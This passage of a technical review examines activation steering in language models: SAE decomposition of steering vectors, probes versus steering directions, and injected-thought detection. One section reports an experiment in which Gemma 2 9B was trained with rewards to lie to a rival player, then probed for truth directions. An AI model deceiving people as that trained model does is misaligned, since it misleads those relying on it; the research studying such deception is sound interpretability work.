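Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in 3.8%. The rate was below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Mean-difference vectors made from Wikipedia text also produced the effect in the 70B model, at a rate of 3.6%, so it wasn't specific to SAE features. The measure misses gradual returns to the topic, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and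 training.

Resistance was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak vectors rarely took the text off topic, and strong ones made it so repetitive that the model couldn't recover. When McKenzie and colleagues applied one strength to all features, the rate of resistance peaked slightly below the calibrated level.

The model can restart without detecting the vector, because reading off-topic words is enough to prompt a correction. Given the beginning of an off-topic response, the unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and those restarts nearly always improved the response. Under steering, the comparable restart rate was 2% to 3%, and only about half of the restarts helped, so the vector makes correction harder.

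The new text could also help the model stay on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues used 447 resistant responses and scored the relevance of text generated under steering. The score was 8.7 with no prefix, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 when the model continued from its own correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. But they chose the 447 responses because the model recovered in them, and they did not filter the continuations from the ordinary passage this way, so some of the remaining gap could reflect chance successes. Generating several new continuations from each correction would remove this bias.

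Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to the restarts. The researchers found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between responses that matched their prompt and responses that didn't. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not have this effect. Some of the 26 features were more active in off-topic text and others were less active, so the result doesn't identify a circuit that detects steering.

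Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but about the same share of restarts succeeded as without the instruction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful. The examples contained no active steering, so the model learned to restart without practicing how to continue while the vector was still being added.

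## Dictionary decomposition: which features a steering vector contains and what reads them

Computing a steering vector from mean differences doesn't show what the vector represents, and the logit lens shows only the tokens it promotes directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might describe the vector more fully as a list of weighted features, but the obvious way to get this list gives the wrong features. Even a correct list doesn't show how later layers respond to those features.

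### How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with that feature's input weights and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat x$ stays close to $x$ while few features are active. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

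A steering vector has as many coordinates as an activation, so a researcher can feed it to the encoder. Ideally, the encoder would decompose a sycophancy vector into a large amount of "agreement", some "flattery" and perhaps an unwanted "informal tone", which the researcher could then remove.

### Why encoding a steering vector directly fails

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons this doesn't work. They made a corrigibility vector for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering worked best, and encoded it with an SAE that has 16,384 features. For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The table gives the five strongest features for the corrigibility vector.

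| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Four of the five features have nearly the same values for both inputs, so they reflect the encoder's biases. Only feature 12695 might be related to corrigibility. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with vectors for six other behaviors, and features 4888 and 15603 ranked highest every time.

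The steering vectors were much shorter than ordinary activations, so the SAE's encoder biases outweighed the dot products between the vectors and the encoder weights. Lengthening the vectors doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations contain a default part that is present regardless of the text, and the SAE learns biases that cancel it. Subtracting the means removes this part from a mean-difference vector, but the encoder still adds the biases.

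Suppose one feature has a bias of +50 and reads the default part, which is −50 in every activation. A second feature has a bias of −1 and reads the concept.

| Input | Default feature | Concept feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation with the concept | −50 + 50 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Zero vector | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 − 1, set to 0 |
| Steering vector | 0 + 50 = 50 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Steering vector, ten times as long | 0 + 50 = 50 | 40 − 1 = 39 |

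The default feature leads the list even for the longer vector, although the vector contains none of it.

The other failure occurs because weights cannot be negative. Suppose $v=A-B$, where $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular feature directions of length one. Ignoring biases, the encoder computes 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, then sets the −1 to zero. The list therefore contains only $A$ and omits $-B$, which is half of the vector.

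The list can also include a feature that doesn't belong. Suppose the dictionary has a third direction $C$, perpendicular to $A$ and with a cosine of −0.82 to $B$. Its dot product with $A-B$ is 0.82, so the encoder marks $C$ as active. A researcher would conclude that the vector adds $A$ and $C$, even though it was made by adding $A$ and subtracting $B$.

Mayne and colleagues found a pair of features like this. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector should subtract it. The SAE gave it a weight of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt and has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 14004.

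Steering vectors often have negative feature components. Of the features active on either positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviors, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt were more active on the negative prompts.

A steering vector may not have a single correct interpretation. Adding $A-B$ weakens $B$ if the text already activates it, but may activate $C$ instead if the text contains no $B$. Mayne and colleagues therefore distinguish a local interpretation, which holds for certain activations, from a global one, which would hold for all of them. They leave open whether a global interpretation exists.

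### Other ways to decompose a vector

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting one feature list from the other. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, the biases largely cancel, and the differences can be negative. However, the result includes the reconstruction errors of both activations. If each activation has length 50 and each reconstruction is off by 5 in an unrelated direction, the combined error is about 7, which is large for a steering vector of length 10.

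A researcher can also use the SAE to encode a text's activation with and without the vector added. Comparing the two shows which features the vector changes on that text, but these vary with the text and the vector's strength. At high strengths, the steered activation may also be unlike anything in the SAE's training data.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a new SAE on differences between activations. They paired each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. Their SAE had only 16 features and no decoder bias, so every reconstruction was just a weighted sum of feature directions. These weights couldn't be negative, but because the SAE learned from differences, it could learn "less of $B$" as a separate direction.

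The components of a vector that contrasted medical texts with general ones included cell signaling, clinical treatment and references to research studies. To test consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, had a language model describe the main change in each response, and measured how similar the descriptions were. The selected components averaged between 0.29 and 0.55, while the whole vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.50. The components scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. Part of this gain came from keeping only components that had passed several checks. Such a dictionary describes only the contrast it was trained on, so its features can't be used to compare unrelated vectors.

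Sparse optimization keeps an existing SAE's decoder directions but finds their weights by search instead of with the encoder. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried this on function vectors, which they call task vectors, in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. In Gemma 1 2B, encoding a vector directly with the SAE gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vector worked noticeably worse than the original. Searching for a few directions that approximate the vector didn't preserve its effect either.

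They then dropped the requirement to match the vector and optimized the weights $\theta$ for the task:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is the loss on prompts without examples when the model is steered with the weighted sum of feature directions. The second term penalizes large weights and drives many of them to zero. Across several models and SAEs, this method removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the effect on the loss. It sometimes improved the effect, so although the resulting sparse vector performs the task, it may work differently from the original.

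Gradient-based attribution keeps the original vector and asks which features carry its effect on a chosen output measure $m$. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) splits the effect of a small increase in strength over all features $f$ and positions $t$ at one layer:

$$\frac{dm}{d\alpha}=\sum_{t,f}\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{tf}}\,\frac{\partial A_{tf}}{\partial\alpha}+\text{error term}$$

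Here $A_{tf}$ is the feature's activation. The two factors are how much steering changes the feature and how much the feature changes the output $m$. A feature that rises by 3 per unit of $\alpha$ but changes $m$ by only 0.01 per unit of activation contributes 0.03. One that rises by 0.2 but changes $m$ by 1 per unit of activation contributes 0.2, so it matters more even though steering changes it less. The error term covers the part of the model's activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

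The two factors can point to very different features. The researchers trained a vector that made a model better at reporting injected concepts. The SAE features most aligned with it concerned function words and punctuation, while the logit lens showed "YES". The method explains only one output measure on one prompt at a time. To cover large changes, the researchers add up the contributions as the vector's strength increases from zero to its full value, much as Cheng and colleagues did.

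*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared attribution with a correlational score on 380 task-feature pairs chosen for their high correlational scores. The correlational score was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering with the feature, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the group. Attribution predicted the right sign for all 380 pairs at moderate steering strengths and for 379 at the highest strength tested.

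### Tracing the downstream readers

A later feature, neuron or attention head is a downstream reader of a direction if its input weights respond to that direction. The simplest way to find readers is from the weights alone. Researchers often use a transcoder for this, a relative of the SAE that takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one as

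$$\text{activation}\times\big(f_{\mathrm{dec}}\cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction the earlier feature writes and $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds the input weights of the later one. For a steering vector, $\alpha v$ replaces the activation and the written direction, so the influence is $\alpha\,v\cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ before normalization. A researcher can compute this for every later feature without running the model. But the product covers only the vector itself, and it doesn't show whether the text brings a feature close enough to its threshold for the shift to matter.

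Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extended the approach to attention by multiplying each feature's direction by the query and key weights of the next layer. This shows whether an active feature changes what a position attends to or how much attention it receives. They also multiplied the directions by the unembedding to predict which tokens each feature promotes. They tested these predictions by removing features whose top tokens formed a coherent group and, for comparison, other features of matched size. Removing the coherent feature changed the predicted token's logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. The weights therefore predict a feature's direct effect on the output well, at least when its top tokens form a coherent group.

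To include indirect effects, a researcher has to steer the model and measure which features change. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) did this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* for every feature of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they generated 896 short texts with the feature's direction added, ran the texts through the unsteered model, and compared the average feature activations with those for unsteered texts.

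One feature was active on the names of months, but only when they followed a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another feature was active on "say" and increased the activation of a feature for "hello". A label based on where a feature is active can therefore describe when the model uses it rather than what it makes the model write.

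Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear map from 50,000 steering vectors to their measured effects. They used it to build vectors that should raise one chosen feature and change others as little as possible. A vector's score is the product of its ratings for topic and coherence, each between 0 and 1, at its best steering strength.

| Vector | Average over nine topics | London |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the matching SAE feature | 0.13 | 0.01 |
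| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Built from measured effects | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Adding an SAE feature's decoder direction is thus often a poor way to make the model produce that feature's concept. The fitted map works better because it accounts for what the later layers do, but it can't show what reads the vector. Chalnev and colleagues measured feature activations on the finished text, so a feature for years becomes more active when the model writes years, whether or not that feature responded to the vector.

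Attribution graphs trace how features influence the output within a single run. Each node is a transcoder feature, and each edge gives one feature's direct influence on another. In the version that *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes, this includes influence that passes through the attention layers in between, with all nonlinear steps frozen at their values for the given text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the graph readable by retaining only the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the final logit, and then only the edges that explain 95% of what remains.

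*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing makes the edge values exact but leaves out any effect on attention patterns. This omission may matter little for refusal vectors, since Cheng and colleagues saw only a small loss when they froze the attention scores. But an analysis with freezing would entirely miss the query-only steering of Torop and colleagues.

### A traced example

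*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows an added vector through several layers. The paper adds concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model never said yes when no vector was added. The paper then searches for the transcoder features responsible for the correct reports.

The features that most strongly promoted the answer "No" were in layers 45 to 61. The main one was highly active without steering and became less active as the vector grew stronger in either direction. The researchers call these features gates. A single transcoder feature can't respond this way to the vector alone, so earlier features must contribute to the response.

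The researchers found hundreds of thousands of candidate features, concentrated in layer 38, whose activity rises with steering strength and whose output directions suppress the gates. Some were specific to the concept, such as features for geological terms in the case of "granite", and others responded to many concepts. When the researchers undid steering's effect on these features, the main gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. An attribution graph for "bread" showed the same route, from food-related and more general features at layer 37 to the gate at layer 45.

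This is a clear case of a reprocessed effect. A vector for bread has no obvious connection with the answer "Yes", but it starts a chain of responses that switches off the default "No".

### Features that respond to inputs and features that drive outputs

The month feature illustrates a more general distinction, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by giving each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rose, with a small adjustment for rank.

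A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

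Arad and colleagues scored 100 features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores were generally high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B using only the model's weights. The share of features whose output directions matched a coherent group of tokens rose from almost nothing in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

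Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. With an output score threshold of 0.9, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Part of this gain comes from selecting more features from later layers, where the average was about 0.8 without selection. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same tokens.

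AxBench, which rates whole responses for concept, fluency and relevance, is a more independent test. In Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues' selected features scored 0.546 at layer 20, compared with 0.293 for their unselected features (an 86% gain), and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.387 (a 21% gain). They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

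Features in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, scored low on both measures. They may still be useful, because the output score depends on the tokens that a feature's direction promotes directly. It can miss a feature whose effect later layers convert into other tokens, such as years instead of months. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the related point that a feature can contribute coherently without pushing the logits in the same direction every time.

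### Do the named features carry the effect?

A decomposition can account for most of a vector's length and still explain little of its effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), 48 to 113 of 16,384 features made up half of the squared length of each of five steering vectors. But the researchers had built those vectors through the SAE, so the vectors were likely to decompose into few features. Length is also a poor guide to effect, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of each concept vector produced most of its effect.

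Changing the named features and measuring the effect is more informative. Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with single features taken from their optimized task vectors. Most features that strongly improved one task had little effect on unrelated ones, but each reproduced only part of the full vector's effect. Translation tasks shared one general feature and also needed another for the language.

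Hiramatsu and colleagues tested a vector for unsafe answers that had little or no effect in most settings. They found that it contained components that pushed the model towards refusing. Removing one of these components clearly changed the vector's effect at the middle layer of both models, but had little or no effect at the later layer. A vector that seems weak can therefore contain components with opposing effects.

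The injected-thought experiments come closest to measuring how much remains unexplained. The researchers reset groups of features to their unsteered values during steering and, in a separate test, inserted those features' steered values into an unsteered run.

| Measure | About 200 gates | About 441,000 earlier features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection under steering | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Detection with the features reset | 10.1% | 13.8% |
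| Detection from inserting the features alone | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Naming the concept when told there is one | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Naming with the features reset | 46.2% | 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, and inserting their steered values reproduced about two thirds. The effect of the earlier features is spread across many more of them, and inserting the steered values of all 441,000 reproduced only about a quarter. Neither group accounts for most of the model's ability to name the concept, so the vector affects naming largely through other components.

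The same study shows that a readable feature may have no causal role. The researchers ranked features by how strongly each one pushed the output towards "Yes" or "No". The 200 that most promoted "No" included the gates, but resetting the 200 that most promoted "Yes" hardly changed detection. Someone relying on the ranking alone would have counted both groups as part of the mechanism.

Other tests support this objection. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on an astronomy model and steered with the features that looked most relevant. On average, these features did worse than a mean-difference vector of the same length. Results varied so much between training runs that a test of one dictionary would have been unreliable.

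A negative result can also mislead. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature direction pointed against the true one, so the first version of the steering test pushed the feature the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. Steering with the correct sign did produce an effect.

Testing features one at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are suppressed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three nearly perpendicular features in small chat models. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced those answers to placeholder text.

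## Comparing probes with steering: why a readable concept may not be steerable

A linear probe's direction, like an SAE feature, may show whether a concept is present but have little effect when added to the residual stream. Simple algebra shows one way this can happen, but there are several other possible causes.

### A perfect probe that steers nothing

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $x_1=s+n$ and $x_2=n$, where $s$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated variation between texts. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes $x_1-x_2=s$, so it recovers the concept exactly. Now suppose the later layers use only the sum $x_1+x_2=s+2n$.

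| Added vector | Change in the probe's score | Change in $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise. Adding the probe's weights to the stream has the same effect as raising $s$ by 2 and lowering $n$ by 1, and these changes partly cancel in the sum $s+n$. The mean difference between texts with $s=1$ and texts with $s=0$ is $(1, 0)$, because $n$ has the same average in both groups.

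In general, let $p$ be the change in the stream when $s$ rises by 1, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the remaining variation. If that variation is Gaussian and the same for both groups, the best linear probe has weights

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}p,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p\propto\Sigma w$$

Researchers who analyze brain recordings call $w$ a filter, because it extracts a signal from the measurements, and $p$ a pattern, because it describes how the signal appears in them. The two point the same way if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, but activations in language models are far from meeting this condition. The example also works when the noise isn't perfectly shared. If each coordinate has additional independent noise with a hundredth of the variance of $n$, the best weights are (1.01, −1).

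If a later layer computes $r^{\top}x$, adding a vector $d$ changes the result by $r^{\top}d$. Ignoring normalization, adding the mean difference changes this value by exactly its average difference between the two groups. Probe weights don't guarantee this, but they can still be the better choice. If the later layers computed $x_1-x_2$ instead, the probe weights would have 1.4 times as much effect as a mean difference of the same length. Which direction steers better depends on the later layers, so it can't be determined from the steered layer's activations alone.

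Later probes in *Stories in Space* may have stopped detecting the shift because later layers removed it, but the example suggests another possible reason. Each probe has its own weights, chosen to cancel the noise at its own layer, so it can miss a vector that is still in the residual stream.

### Correcting a medical model

Sometimes neither probe weights nor mean differences work as steering vectors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a failure labelled overthinking. Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu counted any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as overthinking. Almost all the wrong answers to these questions were that long. Overthinking accounted for 31% of all wrong answers.

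A probe on the last token's activation separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, which is modest because always guessing the larger group would give 66.7%. Its accuracy averaged over the two groups was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 new questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The configurations used mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. The table includes some of these results, along with results from two other kinds of intervention.

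| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the type of failure, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction shared by all failure types | −12.1 |
| Overthinking direction erased | −3.6 |
| Random directions erased (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Trained nonlinear adjustment | +2.8 |

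With steering at a relative strength of about 0.17, 38% to 56% of answers changed in the conditions that Liu examined in detail, though some would have changed anyway because the model samples its tokens. The direction shared by all failure types pointed towards correct answers, yet adding it did the most harm.

Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points. Liu argues that 29 near-zero results are decisive when taken together, but the tests aren't independent because they used the same model, the same set of questions and closely related vectors. Nine configurations in Qwen 2.5 7B also changed accuracy by less than one point.

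The vectors may be poorly suited to the task. Liu computed most of them from activations at the end of the answer, when the reasoning was complete. At the end of the prompt, a probe could predict overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction may therefore reflect how the reasoning went without having influenced it. A fixed vector also can't supply the right answer, which differs from question to question, so it can help only by improving the model's reasoning in general.

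### What the erasure test shows

To test whether the model uses the overthinking direction, Liu erased it at layer 16. With $\hat d$ the mean difference scaled to length one, the operation is

$$h\leftarrow h-\hat d\,\hat d^{\top}h$$

This corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, for a net loss of 3.6 points ($p=0.01$). In the abstract, Liu calls the method LEACE, which is a published technique for removing all linear information about a concept. However, Liu explains in a footnote that the experiment removed only the mean-difference direction and did not test the full LEACE method.

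Liu takes the loss as evidence that the direction plays a part in the computation and doesn't merely accompany the failure. The comparison with random directions does suggest that later layers use something along this direction, but it needn't be the failure signal. Erasing (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example changes the sum from $s+2n$ to $n$, which removes the concept and half of the unrelated variation. Liu's operation also removes the average activation along $\hat d$, which may be large and which later layers may depend on in every text.

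The failure signal probably also survived the erasure. In a separate test, Liu fitted three failure directions on one set of activations and removed them from another, and classification accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Liu favors entanglement as the explanation, meaning that the failure signal shares directions with the computation that produces correct answers. But Liu accepts that the results fit equally well if correct reasoning requires the direction itself.

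Part of the evidence for entanglement is that, on average, 88% of a failure vector's squared length lay along the direction shared by all failure types. Liu also measured a refusal vector, which did steer the model, against the direction shared by the medical failures, and found that only 0.1% of its squared length lay along it. This means refusal is nearly perpendicular to medical errors, but it doesn't establish that refusal is separate from the computations it depends on.

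The nonlinear adjustment, a small network that computes a different change for each activation, corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Its 2.8-point gain in accuracy is preliminary, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs. The activations were more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When the model answered only the 60% of questions on which a correctness probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

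### Three standards applied to a robot model

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three separate standards for a feature. It is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe remains correct when a researcher changes the inputs that the feature depends on. It is steerable if editing the activation makes the model act as it would if its input had really changed. The edit is

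$$\tilde h=h+\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

which raises the probe's score by exactly $\Delta$. In the two-coordinate example, raising the score by 1 means adding (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the sum unchanged. A feature can therefore meet both standards of decodability and still not be steerable.

The researchers applied these standards to π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. The feature was task progress, measured as the fraction of time remaining. A probe at layer 0 explained 95% of its variation. But when they replaced the object in the instruction, for example "pear" with "apple", the probe's output barely changed, though the robot had made no progress on the new task. The probe probably relied on the images alone, so it met only the weak standard.

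A probe at layer 10 did respond to the new instruction after the researchers trained it on examples with changed instructions, but it explained only 33% of the variation in progress on ordinary examples. Training on the changed examples also weakens the test, which was supposed to show whether a probe generalizes to them. And the robot didn't act on the information this probe could read. In a separate test with ten episodes, the robot reached for the original fruit every time after the researchers changed the instruction.

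For the steering test, Bhardwaj and colleagues added a vector along the layer-0 probe's direction to raise progress by 0.2. Probes at all later layers gave the same readings as before, and the robot's movements weren't close to those from later in the demonstration. This is limited evidence that progress can't be steered, because the researchers tried only one direction at one layer and one strength, and that direction came from the probe that had failed the stronger standard. They also didn't check whether the later layers cancelled the vector or the later probes failed to detect it.

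The standard may be too strict for this feature. Later in a task, the robot's arm is in a different place and the camera shows a different scene. Even a perfect edit to a stored progress variable would leave the model with the current images, so we should not expect the model to produce the later movements exactly.

### Truth directions that barely change answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found that a direction that works better as a probe can work worse as a steering vector. The experiment used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

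A probe trained only on ally trials can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same on those trials. On rival trials they are opposites, and at the final layer this probe ranked those trials almost exactly backwards, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

But adding the perfect probe's direction, at relative strengths of up to 1.35, made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful. Jayabahu also tested a version of Gemma that had been given instructions to lie rather than rewards. When the true bit was 1, steering at layer 32 with the perfect probe's direction produced shares of truthful answers from 37% to 52%, while the ally-only direction produced shares from 16% to 93%.

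The difference between the directions depended on depth.

| Layer (of 42) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.773 | 0.603 | 0.540 |
| Direction with the larger effect | Neither | Neither | Ally-only | Ally-only | Neither has much effect |

The ally-only direction probably steers better because it also reflects the answer the model is about to give. Layer 40 may be too late to steer with either direction, because the model may already have converted its answer into a letter, so changing the bit would have no further effect. Jayabahu didn't identify the cause.

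Even the successful steering may not have changed the bit the model uses to compute its answer. If the model still had to reverse the bit for a rival, adding the direction for 1 should have made it answer 0, but it made the answer 1 more common. At layer 24 and relative strengths of 0.92 or more, adding either direction produced the answer 1 on every trial, and subtracting it produced 0. This fits a push towards an answer, although changing the bit after the model had already reversed it would look the same. Jayabahu adds that steering in the same direction on every trial can't show whether the model uses the true bit.

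Erasing the direction was also inconclusive. The model's behavior stayed the same, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the erasure hadn't removed the information. Liu's experiment lacks this check on the steered model. Replacing the entire activation did reverse the model's answers, which suggests that the site carries the information the model uses, in directions that the probe's weights don't capture.

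### A transplant that works where a vector fails

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) compared a transplant with an added vector at a similar site. The model was an eight-layer transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained to predict the effect of an intervention from observed data. When correlation and causation disagreed, its predictions followed the correlation, even though a linear probe could recover the causal structure from its activations.

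Xun replaced the activations of the evidence tokens in the middle layers with activations from a matched run that behaved as intended. In 48 cases selected from 608, doing this at the best site changed behavior 89% as much as blanking out the evidence did. The steering vector was the average activation of these tokens with the evidence blanked out, minus their average with it intact. Xun then fitted a line to the predicted effects against the true ones. Perfect predictions would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

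| Steering strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
| Slope | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.572 |

The intercept fell but stayed far above the target of 0.08 that Xun had set in advance. Two non-zero strengths are too few to establish the plateau Xun describes. At full strength, the slope and the intercept both fell by 31%, so steering mainly shrank all the model's predictions in these cases and did little to correct the bias.

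Computing a separate vector for each case instead of using a fixed one changed the results by less than 0.03, so the transplant's advantage probably doesn't come only from adapting to the case. The transplant also gave each evidence token its own replacement, while steering added the same vector to all of them. The information that steering lacks may therefore be in the differences between tokens.

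### Steering when the answer isn't readable

A concept can also be steerable without being readable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, had expected the reverse, that on some tasks the model's activations would contain the right answer but steering would fail. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses, in base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

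Each task had eight prompt wordings. For each wording, Nadaf averaged the last token's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. The resulting function vectors usually worked with other wordings. Testing each vector on the other seven wordings gave 56 directed pairs per task and 4,032 in total. In the base Llama model, accuracy on antonyms was 74% with both the original and new wordings. Accuracy fell most for translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%.

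To measure readability, Nadaf applied the logit lens to unsteered prompts and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens at the best layer. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both measures, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

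The pattern Nadaf predicted appeared in only three combinations, all in Mistral models. Two involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence. For that task, the readability test had only two possible answers, positive or negative, so guessing would pass a 10% threshold.

The ten combinations in the opposite cell include some large gaps between steering and logit lens accuracy. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of cases. Another table gives an average steering accuracy of 66.5% for this task. Steering mostly worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in roughly the last third of the network.

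The logit lens, however, tests for the answer, such as "Paris", while the function vector represents the task of naming a capital. After steering, the model can compute the answer in later layers, so an unsteered activation need not contain it. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. A low score there means that the unsteered model was unlikely to begin its response with the answer, not that the lens missed a hidden answer.

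The scoring also favors steering. The lens has to find the first token of the answer, while steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens. In three of the ten combinations, the task is to give a word's first letter, and repeating the word would count as correct. For another of the ten, naming a word's category in the base Llama model, the paper elsewhere reports a steering accuracy of 8.5%, which is below the threshold.

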